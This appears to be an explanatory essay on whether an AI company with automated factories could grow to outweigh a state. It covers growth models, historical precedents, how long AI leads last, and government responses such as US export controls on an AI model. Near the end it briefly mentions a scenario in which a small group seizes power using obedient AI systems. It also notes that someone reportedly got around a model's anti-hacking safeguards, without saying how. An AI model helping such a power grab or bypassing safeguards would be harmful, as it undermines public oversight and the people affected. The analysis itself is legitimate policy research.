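| Binder, with 2017 methods | About 14 months | Purchases and equipment of 398 industries | Robots and computers replace every worker |
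| Binder, with better methods | 4 to 8 months | Older tables and differences between plants | Owners can combine the best methods |
| Forethought, from animals | Days or weeks | Breeding of flies and rats | Machines could copy themselves as animals do |

### Weak links

Most economists expect much slower growth, mainly because production is only as fast as its slowest essential step. A restaurant with an infinitely fast kitchen can still serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry.

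Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this idea with the formula

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below one, every task is essential. If machines did some of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks now account for a share s of all costs, output would be multiplied by

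(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at one half, this works like saving time on a job. Cutting a third of the hours from each job lets the same people finish 1.5 times as many. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work makes up about a third of the American economy, so at that σ unlimited AI would raise output by 50 per cent. They think σ is closer to 0.3, which would make the gain less than 20 per cent. Software is about 2 per cent of the economy, so making it free and unlimited would add 2 per cent or less to output.

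The formula gives the gain at one moment and assumes nobody changes jobs. Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks and help with research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its present trend. If they improve everywhere as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people still have to do some of the tasks. This is a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limits on energy and materials.

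The simulations rely on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti compiled by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic" and the results preliminary. Another critic, Bayesian Investor, expects faster growth in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because he or she thinks machines would take over tasks earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

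Weak-link models do not rule out an industrial explosion. In an earlier one, published in 2019 by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, bottlenecks can hold growth down while people still do some of the work. They too found that growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) reviews several kinds of model and finds that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if people still did the research. Binder therefore argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

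Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. An expert can expect highly capable AI and still think that people will do a few essential jobs for a long time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the essential tasks that limit total output.

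Jones and Tonetti suggest several jobs that would be hard to automate, including calming a confused patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would slow the growth of national income, but it would not stop anyone from making steel. Binder measures physical output for this reason, and thinks that the work of doctors, lawyers and babysitters makes no difference to how fast it could grow. A shortage of electricians, however, could stop a factory from opening, so the shortages that matter most to a firm that wants factories are in construction, repair and the supply of special parts.

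### If people still had to do one task in 20

Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone who had done the other 19 tasks could help with the last one.

A hypothetical factory has 100 workers who each do an equal share of the work, and five of them do the wiring. Machines then take over everything except wiring. If the other 95 workers become electricians, the factory has 20 times as many electricians and can make 20 times as much. If nobody changes jobs, it still has five electricians, and output doesn't grow if every product needs the same amount of wiring.

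Jones and Tonetti's model gives the result when other tasks can partly make up for the missing one. The table assumes that all tasks are equally important at the start, that people are equally good at all of them and that machines do 95 per cent of them in unlimited amounts. The formulas are 20^(σ/(1−σ)) if nobody moves and 20^(1/(1−σ)) if everyone does.

| σ | Rise in output if nobody changes jobs | Rise in output if everyone moves to the last task |
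|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | None | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder's claim is therefore right for a fixed recipe, and understates the growth possible with a more flexible one, as long as people can move to the tasks that still need them. If only half of the 95 could learn wiring, output would rise about tenfold instead of twentyfold. Training is the main difficulty, though AI-directed human labour could make it much quicker. The number 20 is also only an illustration. If people had to do one task in five, a fixed recipe would allow only fivefold growth.

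A firm can grow further than a whole country before running short of electricians, since it can hire them from other companies. A twentyfold rise is also a little more than four doublings, which would take about a decade if the first two take as long as Binder's model suggests. Binder expects people to have found ways to automate the remaining tasks by then.

### Slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think even very capable AI would take decades to change the economy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest, especially where mistakes are dangerous and users have to learn from experience when they can trust a system.

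Electricity is the usual example of slow adoption. Power stations began selling it in the 1880s, but American factories did not finish switching to it until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee. Many owners waited to rebuild until their old factories wore out.

Binder replies that AI workers would be easier to adopt than a new kind of engine, because employers already know how to use skilled workers. Businesses have also adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. Binder adds that nobody knows whether AI will be able to do all human cognitive work in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption are a "rounding error" compared with that uncertainty.

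The reply is reasonable for someone forecasting the century, but a few years is longer than a firm's 18-month lead in software. The firm would not have to wait for other companies to adopt its systems, however, if it could build new factories of its own. The history of electricity is therefore a better guide to how fast the whole economy would change than to how fast one company could. The analogy is also imperfect because AI systems, unlike electric motors, could explain to factory owners how to use them.

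### Waiting times and permits

Like wafer runs and wear tests, setting concrete and curing a furnace's heat-resistant lining take a certain amount of time, however clever the manager is.

A long wait does not by itself set the doubling time. If a mine takes three years to open and the firm doubles in size every year, the firm can start enough mines today for an industry eight times as large. But it then has to spend a large part of its present output on projects that produce nothing for three years. Binder describes the effect with an economy that has only one industry, whose growth rate g satisfies

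g = r × e^(−g × τ)

where r is the growth rate without any wait and τ is the waiting time in years. If r is 1, the industry doubles every 8 months without a wait and every 15 months with a wait of a year. If its machines then become ten times as productive, it still needs about 5 months. Better machines help less and less as the waiting time becomes a larger part of each doubling. A firm with superhuman software would gain more at that point by finding a concrete that sets faster, or by designing factories that need less of it.

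Getting permits can take much longer than construction. Binder's estimate of four to eight months leaves out all the time that officials take, and even the slower estimates allow only six months on average between paying for a building and using it. Binder agrees that regulation would slow the machines down but doubts that it could stop them. If one American state banned them, companies could build in a neighboring one, and if a country refused them, others would grow richer. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, gives a doubling time for output of roughly one year even under heavy regulation.

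Binder's tables give some support for this once growth is under way. With plants running day and night and equipment arriving in about five weeks, raising the average delay for buildings from three months to two years lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 17. Delays slow growth much more at the beginning. If new capital of every kind takes a year to come into use, the economy's first doubling takes 5.6 years instead of 2.4, even when the planner can invest as much as it likes. Slow permits would therefore hurt a firm most in its first few years, while it still had better software than its rivals.

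## How large the firm would have to become to outweigh a state

A firm's automated industry would start much smaller than a large country. Even if it doubled every year, the time it took to outweigh that country would depend on the initial gap as well as the industry's growth rate.

### One company against the world

Forethought's Tom Davidson describes how a single company might outproduce the rest of the world. It first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else. It then protects the monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, which it can afford because its lead attracts investors or because its algorithms get more out of each chip. By then AI does far more thinking than people do, so the company controls nearly all of the world's intellectual work. It then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another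 company catches up.

The threshold is half of world output because Davidson expects larger trading blocs to grow faster than smaller ones once machines build machines. If a firm produced less than half, the rest of the world could trade without it and stay ahead.

Davidson assumes, generously by his own account, that the company already has $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital must grow 400-fold to match it, which takes about 8.6 doublings. If its capital doubled every month, the company would succeed, reaching $512 trillion in nine months. At one doubling a year, which is roughly what Davidson expects soon after AI can do all human work, it would need about 8.6 years.

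Davidson concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't, because it would need a strong monopoly, machines that copy themselves very quickly and a government that does not intervene. A later note makes this somewhat more likely, because Davidson now thinks the analysis should assume AI as it would be just after a rapid advance in software, and such AI might invent much faster ways to build things. One critic of the essay puts the chance that it could develop radically new production technology in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5 per cent, which is a low threshold. Nobody has yet built an industrial system that copies itself.

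American makers of vehicles, machinery and primary metals held about $970 billion of fixed capital in 2023, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes government statistics. A firm that began with $200 billion, about what Anthropic had in cash after its share sale, would have to double its capital 2.3 times just to match them.

A country like the United States starts much closer to half of world output than a firm does. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, according to Forethought. If American output grew eightfold while the rest of the world's output stayed the same, the American share would rise from a quarter to about 70 per cent. The same growth would take a firm from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

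### A formula for any target

The same calculation works for any target. If the firm's capital starts at S and doubles every d years, and the target's starts at T and doubles every D years, the firm catches up after

years = log₂(T ÷ S) ÷ (1/d − 1/D)

The first part, log₂(T ÷ S), is the number of doublings that separate the firm from the target at the start. The firm makes 1/d doublings a year and the target makes 1/D, so the part in brackets is how many doublings the firm gains on the target each year. If the target does not grow, 1/D is zero. If the target doubles as fast as the firm, the firm never catches up. A leader with the kind of advantage described in RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) doubles faster than the target, so the part in brackets stays above zero.

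The table assumes that the firm starts with $1 trillion and that the targets do not grow.

| Firm's doubling time | American manufacturing capital ($5.7 trillion) | All American fixed capital ($95.7 trillion) | World capital ($400 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5 months | 6.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 6.6 years | 8.6 years |
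| 2 years | 5 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| 4 years | 10 years | 26 years | 35 years |

The manufacturing figure is CEIC's for 2023, and the national figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). Forethought gets the world figure by multiplying yearly world output, about $100 trillion, by four.

All three targets are rough. The manufacturing figure includes the value of past research, which is probably why the chemical industry, which includes drug companies, accounts for $1.6 trillion of it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2026) puts the property, plant and equipment of American manufacturing corporations at only $2.4 trillion. Households and non-profit organisations own $33.5 trillion of American fixed capital, most of it houses, while equipment of every kind comes to $11.3 trillion. A firm could therefore rival the country's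 industry without matching its total fixed capital.

Such differences have a small effect on the answer, because halving the target saves only one doubling. American fixed capital is a little over three times yearly output. If that ratio held for the whole world, the world target would be about $300 trillion and the firm would need 8.2 doublings instead of 8.6. A mistake about the doubling time matters much more, because a firm that doubles every two years instead of every year takes twice as long to reach any target.

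The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. If growth sped up as in the previous section's example, where the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in size, a firm that began with yearly doublings would match the world's capital in about five years.

### If the target grows too

The world's capital is growing slowly. Axios' *The world is richer than ever* (2026) reports that global household wealth rose by $40 trillion in a year, but only 20 per cent of the gain came from new real capital. That is $8 trillion, or 2 per cent of the $400 trillion stock. At that rate, the stock would double in about 35 years.

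If the firm sold its AI, the target's growth would speed up, because customers like the German manufacturer in Davidson's example would use the AI to build their own robots and factories. The next table shows how long a firm that doubles every year would need to outweigh the target in that case.

| Target's doubling time | American manufacturing capital | All American fixed capital | World capital |
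|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2.6 years | 6.8 years | 8.9 years |
| 4 years | 3.3 years | 8.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 2 years | 5 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| 18 months | 7.5 years | 20 years | 26 years |
| 1 year | Never | Never | Never |

In Binder's model, the American economy first doubles in about four years. If the rest of the world grew at that pace, the firm would still overtake it, but about three years later than if the rest of the world did not grow. If the economies of the firm's customers came to double every 18 months, overtaking would take 25 years.

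The firm would also have to buy from the economy it was outgrowing. If it still bought 5 per cent of its new capital from others during its last yearly doubling, from $200 trillion to $400 trillion, it would spend $10 trillion, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. Suppliers who could sell that much would be growing very fast themselves.

A large state can also invest on a scale that a firm would take years to reach. China put $11.9 trillion into productive capital in 2024, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by ITIF (2026), an American technology-policy institute. The figure is adjusted for China's lower prices and includes research and software. A firm that started with $1 trillion and doubled every year would add $1 trillion in its first year, $8 trillion in its fourth and $16 trillion in its fifth, when it would first exceed China's 2024 total.

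### What the output would be good for

Dollar totals are a poor measure of power, because a trillion dollars of data centres cannot do what a trillion dollars of steelworks and machine tools can. Prices would also fall as machines took over production, and Binder argues that military power depends on how much an economy builds, not on what its output costs. An outsider judging whether a firm was starting to outweigh a state would learn more from the firm's steel, electricity, machine tools and working robots than from its market value.

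Industry has long been a source of military strength. Binder points out that war planners funded the early American input-output tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms. American factories made about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, while Japan's made about 28,000. Binder expects industry to add even more to military strength in an automated economy, because it would need no workers in its arms factories and fewer and fewer soldiers.

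The firm's factories would also have to be able to make weapons. A robot factory already uses motors, batteries, cameras and chips, which make up much of a drone, but it makes no explosives. Explosives come from specialised chemical plants, which is one reason American and European output of artillery shells rose only 1.7-fold a year during the war in Ukraine. Armed forces also need intelligence, repairs, supplies, bases and a chain of command. In most countries a private company needs a government licence to make weapons, so having the factories would not be enough for it to arm itself lawfully.

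Stockpiles matter more than production in a short conflict. Suppose a state has a million drones and makes another million a year, while a firm has none but can make four million a year. The firm would have fewer drones for the first four months. When Japan went to war with the United States, it had more aircraft carriers in the Pacific, and American industry needed a couple of years to reverse the balance.

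A lead in time can become a lead in quantity. If two producers follow the same path and one is L years ahead, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as large, where d is the doubling time. In Binder's example, a two-year head start with yearly doublings gives the leader four times the production. Forethought compares two countries, one with an economy 50 per cent larger than the other's. At today's growth of 3 per cent a year, the smaller country is 14 years behind. If it stays 14 years behind until both economies double every two years, the leader will be 128 times as large. The calculation assumes that the smaller country never catches up by copying, but Davidson is unsure whether that would hold.

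*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and Will MacAskill, also discusses why a country with twice a rival's output might have a 30-year technological lead, enough to dominate the rival militarily. The figure presumably comes from the 30 years that economies have recently taken to double. However, higher output does not always come with more advanced technology. China's manufacturers produce more than one and a half times as much as America's, but its armed forces are not decades ahead.

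Nuclear weapons weaken the link between economic output and power even more. South Korea has an economy about 60 times as large as North Korea's but still has good reason not to attack it.

### Owning a factory and controlling it

The value of a share depends on a government whose courts will enforce the owner's claim. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, and carmakers around the world ran short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Each government could control the parts of the company on its own territory, regardless of who owned the shares.

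An AI firm with factories in ten countries would have ten governments in this position. Its host state would also have power over its software. Binder notes that the US government briefly put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under export controls days after its release. Moving factories into space would not free the firm from its host state, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do there.

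A firm could also control factories without owning them. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Ukraine and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked it remotely. A firm whose AI ran other people's factories might be able to shut the factories down in the same way. It could not easily make them produce what it wanted, because the people on site could disconnect the software, bar the gates or call the police. That would change if robots did most of the work and nobody was left who knew how to run the plant by hand.

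### Dependence comes earlier

A state could find it hard to refuse a firm whose output was still tiny. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite internet near occupied Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, and Elon Musk declined. SpaceX had less than $5 billion in sales that year, but it could influence the war because Ukraine's army had no good substitute for Starlink.

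To avoid losing a service, a customer would pay at most the daily loss from going without it multiplied by the number of days it would take to replace it. If a government would lose $100 million a day without a firm's AI and could switch to a competitor in 30 days, the firm's threat to withdraw it is worth up to $3 billion. If switching would take two years, the threat is worth up to $73 billion. The threat works only while the firm's AI is much better than the alternatives.

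A state and a large firm that supplies it usually depend on each other. When Musk and President Trump quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts. Musk said the company would retire the spacecraft that carried American astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. A firm that still buys its chips, power and magnets from others has a lot to lose from such a dispute. Owning physical capital would help it hold out longer, which could matter well before its output approached the state's.

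### A firm in a small country

A firm would outweigh its host state soonest if that state were small. Iceland produces less than $40 billion a year, so by Davidson's ratio it has about $150 billion of capital, and a firm with $1 trillion would be more than six times as large from the start. Israel produces about $600 billion a year and would have about $2.4 trillion of capital, which the firm would pass after 1.3 doublings.

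Some critics of Davidson's essay think that even a country of Israel's size could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead in AI and nobody attacked or embargoed it. Its AI company would sell software, drugs, films and advice, and spend the income on minerals, labour and new kinds of factory. If progress ran at 100 times its usual pace, six months would equal 50 years of ordinary military development. Binder gives the idea some support, since a small population matters much less when machines do the work.

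The critics' version of the scenario requires a rather odd starting point, in which Israel has 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States has more than ten times as much. The critics concede that the Americans would probably catch up quickly. Davidson objects that the company and its government would have to act as one. Left to itself, the company would trade mostly with foreign businesses, because most of the useful factories and suppliers are abroad. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the gains, or wait six months and deal with the next company to develop similar AI. The critics reply that the company could pay ASML's suppliers to work for it instead. Davidson thinks this would still delay the company by many months, since ASML's factories contain years of those suppliers' output.

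Davidson's argument is the stronger one if the lead is only six months. If the company could keep its monopoly for years, ASML would have no rival AI company to wait for.

A small host also gives a firm little protection. Ten companies, mostly American, pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax, and the Irish government argued for years that Apple owed it no additional tax. In 2024 the European Union's highest court ordered Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion anyway. A firm that had outgrown Iceland or Israel would still depend on larger countries for customers, materials and safe shipping, and those countries could cut it off without its host's consent.

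### The East India Company and other precedents

Companies have governed territory before. The English East India Company received a royal charter in 1600 that gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and won the right to collect the region's taxes in 1765. By the early nineteenth century it governed much of India and had an army of roughly 200,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own.

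| Company | Power at its height | How the state responded |
|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Governed much of India with its own army | Britain took over its territories in 1858 |
| Hudson's Bay Company | Claimed more than a third of what is now Canada | Canada acquired its land in 1870 for £300,000 |
| Standard Oil | Refined about 90 per cent of American oil | The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911 |
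| Samsung | Makes about a fifth of South Korea's exports | Courts jailed its leader in 2017 and 2021, and the president pardoned him in 2022 |

None of these companies came to outweigh its home state. The East India Company overpowered Indian rulers, but it relied on Britain for its charter, its naval protection and, in 1773, a loan of £1.4 million to save it from bankruptcy. Parliament attached conditions to the loan, gave the government control of the Company's political affairs in 1784, and ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. The Company was most powerful far from Britain, in places where the British state had little reason to stop it.

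An AI firm would differ from the East India Company in several ways. The Company grew rich mainly by trading and by taxing land it had conquered, and its assets could not copy themselves. Most of its soldiers were Indians, and many of them rebelled in 1857, which brought about the Company's end. Robots might not rebel, although they could fail or obey someone else. The Company was also hard to supervise because letters between London and Calcutta took about half a year by sea, while an AI firm's largest factories would probably be within a few hours' travel of its regulators.

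The pace would be faster too. Britain took 85 years to go from rescuing the East India Company in 1773 to ruling India directly. A firm that began with $1 trillion and doubled every year would match all the capital in the United States in less than seven years.

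## Whether governments and rivals would have time to respond

Even with very fast growth, a firm would need years to build enough industry to rival a state. Governments and competitors could use those years to respond. The argument that they would have enough time goes like this:

1. Chip factories, power plants and large numbers of robots take years to build.
2. Outsiders can see the firm building them.
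3. Before the firm finishes, rivals match its software or a government intervenes.
4. The firm therefore fails to turn its lead into industrial power.

The first step of the argument is sound for a firm that wants to outproduce its host state. It is much weaker for a firm that only needs the state to depend on it, because that takes hardly any factories. Building time also matters less if the firm starts early. An advanced fab takes about 35 months to build in the best case, so a firm that started construction two years before its software pulled ahead would need the lead to last only about 11 months.

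The second step holds for the buildings but less so for their purpose. Nobody could overlook a chip factory that covers nine square kilometres, but a ten-gigawatt power contract looks the same whether the firm wants to serve chatbot users or run an automated industry. Many AI firms also lease their buildings, so an observer has to count what landlords and suppliers buy as well. The software lead may be invisible, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

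The conclusion is too strong even if the other steps are right, because the firm keeps whatever it has built by the time its software lead ends.

That leaves the third step, which depends on how long AI leads last and how fast governments act.

### How long AI leads last

The easiest lead to measure is the one over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber security. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

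The estimated lag of open models depends heavily on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the longer figure is probably more accurate. Developers' own comparisons deserve even more caution. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for its open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and that the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. By contrast, CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, judged another leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable in cyber security than the strongest closed American models.

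The leading American companies are closer to each other than open models are to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark all came out between February and April 2026 and score within about four points of each other on Epoch AI's index of capability. Open models' four-month lag corresponds to eight points, so four points is roughly two months. The margins of error are larger than the differences between the four models, so their order is uncertain.

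A leading firm is usually a few months ahead of its closest competitor and four to ten months ahead of the best models that anyone can download. Both leads are much shorter than the time it takes to build a chip factory.

Governments would find it hard to make such leads last longer. Forethought points out that competitors can train their models on the answers of any model sold online, and that spies and hackers are difficult to stop. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is irreversible. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers then lose control of the model. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the US government only a narrow way to regulate such releases.

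But all these gaps come from a period when the leading firms were improving at similar speeds. If one firm's AI began to do most of its research, the gap could widen quickly. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and then improves at four times the usual pace for a year, while its rival continues at the usual pace. The leader makes four years' worth of progress and the rival makes one, so the rival ends the year 40 months behind, measured at the usual pace. In the best case, a fab could be built in that time. The rival could catch up sooner by copying the leader, or by automating its own research a few months later.

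A rival that matched the software would still be behind if it had fewer chips, since a company with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the AI. Physical know-how also spreads more slowly than software. China has been trying for years to reproduce ASML's lithography machines, while its AI developers are only months behind the leaders. A firm that used a short software lead to learn how to make something difficult might keep its manufacturing advantage for much longer.

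### How quickly governments have acted

A US government order has already led an AI company to withdraw its products within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic was ordered to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

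The Commerce Department issued the order using export-control powers. Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to pull back the model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). In its statement, Anthropic did not mention a refusal and called the order a misunderstanding.

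The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Other cases range from weeks to years:

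| Case | What the government did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| American car makers, 1942 | Ended civilian car production after entering the war | About nine weeks |
| American steel mills, 1952 | President Truman seized them to prevent a strike | One day, but the Supreme Court reversed it after eight weeks |
| General Motors, 2020 | President Trump ordered it to make ventilators | Three weeks to the first deliveries |
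| Google, 2020–25 | Sued over its search monopoly | Nearly five years to a ruling on remedies |
| AT&T, 1974–84 | Sued to break up the telephone monopoly | Over nine years |

The quick cases were emergencies in which a few officials could decide. General Motors had also started preparing to make ventilators before the president's order, so the three-week figure overstates how quickly the order worked. Antitrust cases take years because the government has to prove its claims in court and the company can appeal. Google kept its Chrome browser at the end of its case, although the government had asked the court to force a sale.

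Governments can stop things much faster than they can build them. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 but did not reach its target of one aircraft an hour until 1944. A government that wanted to match an AI firm's industry would face the same waits for turbines and lithography machines as the firm. If it only wanted to stop the firm, it could cut off its power or forbid a sale.

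Slow procedures can hurt the firm as well as help it. A firm facing an antitrust suit can usually keep growing until the court decides. But if it needs a full environmental impact statement, it has to wait, and between 2010 and 2018 American federal agencies took four and a half years on average to complete one.

### Noticing, agreeing and being willing

The five hours in June measure only how long it took to carry out a decision. Before that, officials had to notice a problem, agree on what to do and want to do it.

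*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Mayer Brown, reports that an American company contacted senior US officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That contact is part of why officials noticed the problem. The government had taken part in testing the model before its release, so access to a model does not guarantee that officials will find what later worries them.

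Agreement was easy because the commerce secretary could sign the order alone. A plan to limit a company's factories might need several agencies, a new law or the consent of other countries. Suppose a government notices a fab 12 months after work begins and takes another 12 to agree on a response. In the best case for the firm, it would have chips in volume 11 months later. If noticing takes 24 months and agreement still takes 12, the government is a month too late, however quickly it then acts.

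The government acted quickly, but its legal authority was open to challenge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment, but that an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer sued to overturn the order. Export controls also seem unlikely to stop an American factory from making robots for American buyers.

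Governments' willingness to respond is the most uncertain of all. In October, the day after the first full meeting of a White House task force on AI, Michael told an interviewer that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The administration came to office opposing AI regulation, but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes it as shaping the industry through interventions in individual cases, without clear rules. It has also set up a framework for reviewing new models, which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls "voluntary" in name only. The administration had not published the framework by October, and Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

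All this shows that the government is ready to act quickly over hacking and national security, but much less about what it would do if an AI firm became a very large manufacturer. Most governments want factories, as Texas did when it gave SpaceX a grant, so they would have to change their minds about that firm before they used the time they had to respond.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

In a RAND report on decisive economic advantage, the economist Tobias Sytsma tests how much a late response could achieve. Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a following one in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Some versions also track other capital. Together these gaps determine how much richer the leader is.

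The gaps affect each other. Better AI is useful in more places, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and catch-up investment work in the other direction. If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the two main equations are

Change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

Change in use gap = c × quality gap − d × use gap

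Here b measures how much the leader learns from wider use, c how much better AI increases use, and d how fast the follower catches up in using it. If a is negative, copying gradually closes the quality gap, and the lead keeps growing only if b × c exceeds d × |a|. If a is positive, the leader's AI helps improve itself, and the gap widens even without the other terms.

In one of Sytsma's examples, b is 0.05, c is 0.1, and both gaps would close on their own at 25 per cent a year. The product of b and c is 0.005, well below the threshold of 0.0625, so the follower catches up. In another, b and c are both 0.9 and the gaps would close on their own at 20 per cent a year. The product is 0.81, well above the threshold of 0.04, so the lead grows even though the AI does not improve itself.

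Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the unknown values at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Depending on the head start and how quickly capital adjusts, 20 to 24 per cent of the runs converged, meaning the follower tended to catch up. In about half of all runs, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. These gaps took about ten years on average to appear, and 96 per cent of them involved self-improving AI. A longer head start produced more of them but hardly changed how many runs converged.

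Sytsma then repeated the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. The responses included "denial", which restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and new hardware, and "containment", which limits where the leader can sell, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

| Response begun at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gaps prevented, with self-improving AI | Hundredfold gaps prevented, without it |
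|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped. With self-improving AI, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when the follower began it early, twice as many as when the follower waited until the gap was fivefold.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The value of a is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, which means about 62 per cent of the runs assume self-improving AI from the start. Nobody has measured this value for a whole economy. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs with self-improving AI reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Weighting the runs to give self-improvement a one-in-five chance would reduce the share of hundredfold gaps from about half to about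 20 per cent.

The results for denial have similar limits. The 93 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs. The 12 per cent figure partly reflects how mild "strong" denial is, since it lowers a by just 0.06. If a starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the gap keeps widening. A response that cut off most of the leader's chips could do far more.

The model also describes two economies, while a firm operates inside one. The figures probably understate what a host state could do, because a host can switch off the firm's power, change its licences or arrest its managers, whereas the follower in the model can restrict what a foreign rival buys. The figures also rest on the assumption that someone wants to resist. The host of a leading AI firm may prefer to help, because it belongs to the leading economy and collects taxes on the firm's growth.

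### When a delay would not help

The government may be the firm's partner. A government that buys the firm's software for its armed forces and sees it as an advantage over China has reasons to speed up the firm's permits and find the firm more electricity. Forethought considers an extreme case in which a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI systems to run the government. Officials who might have stopped the firm would then have lost their jobs or authority. In less extreme cases, a government could still restrain a partner, as the US government did in June with a company whose models it had been testing.

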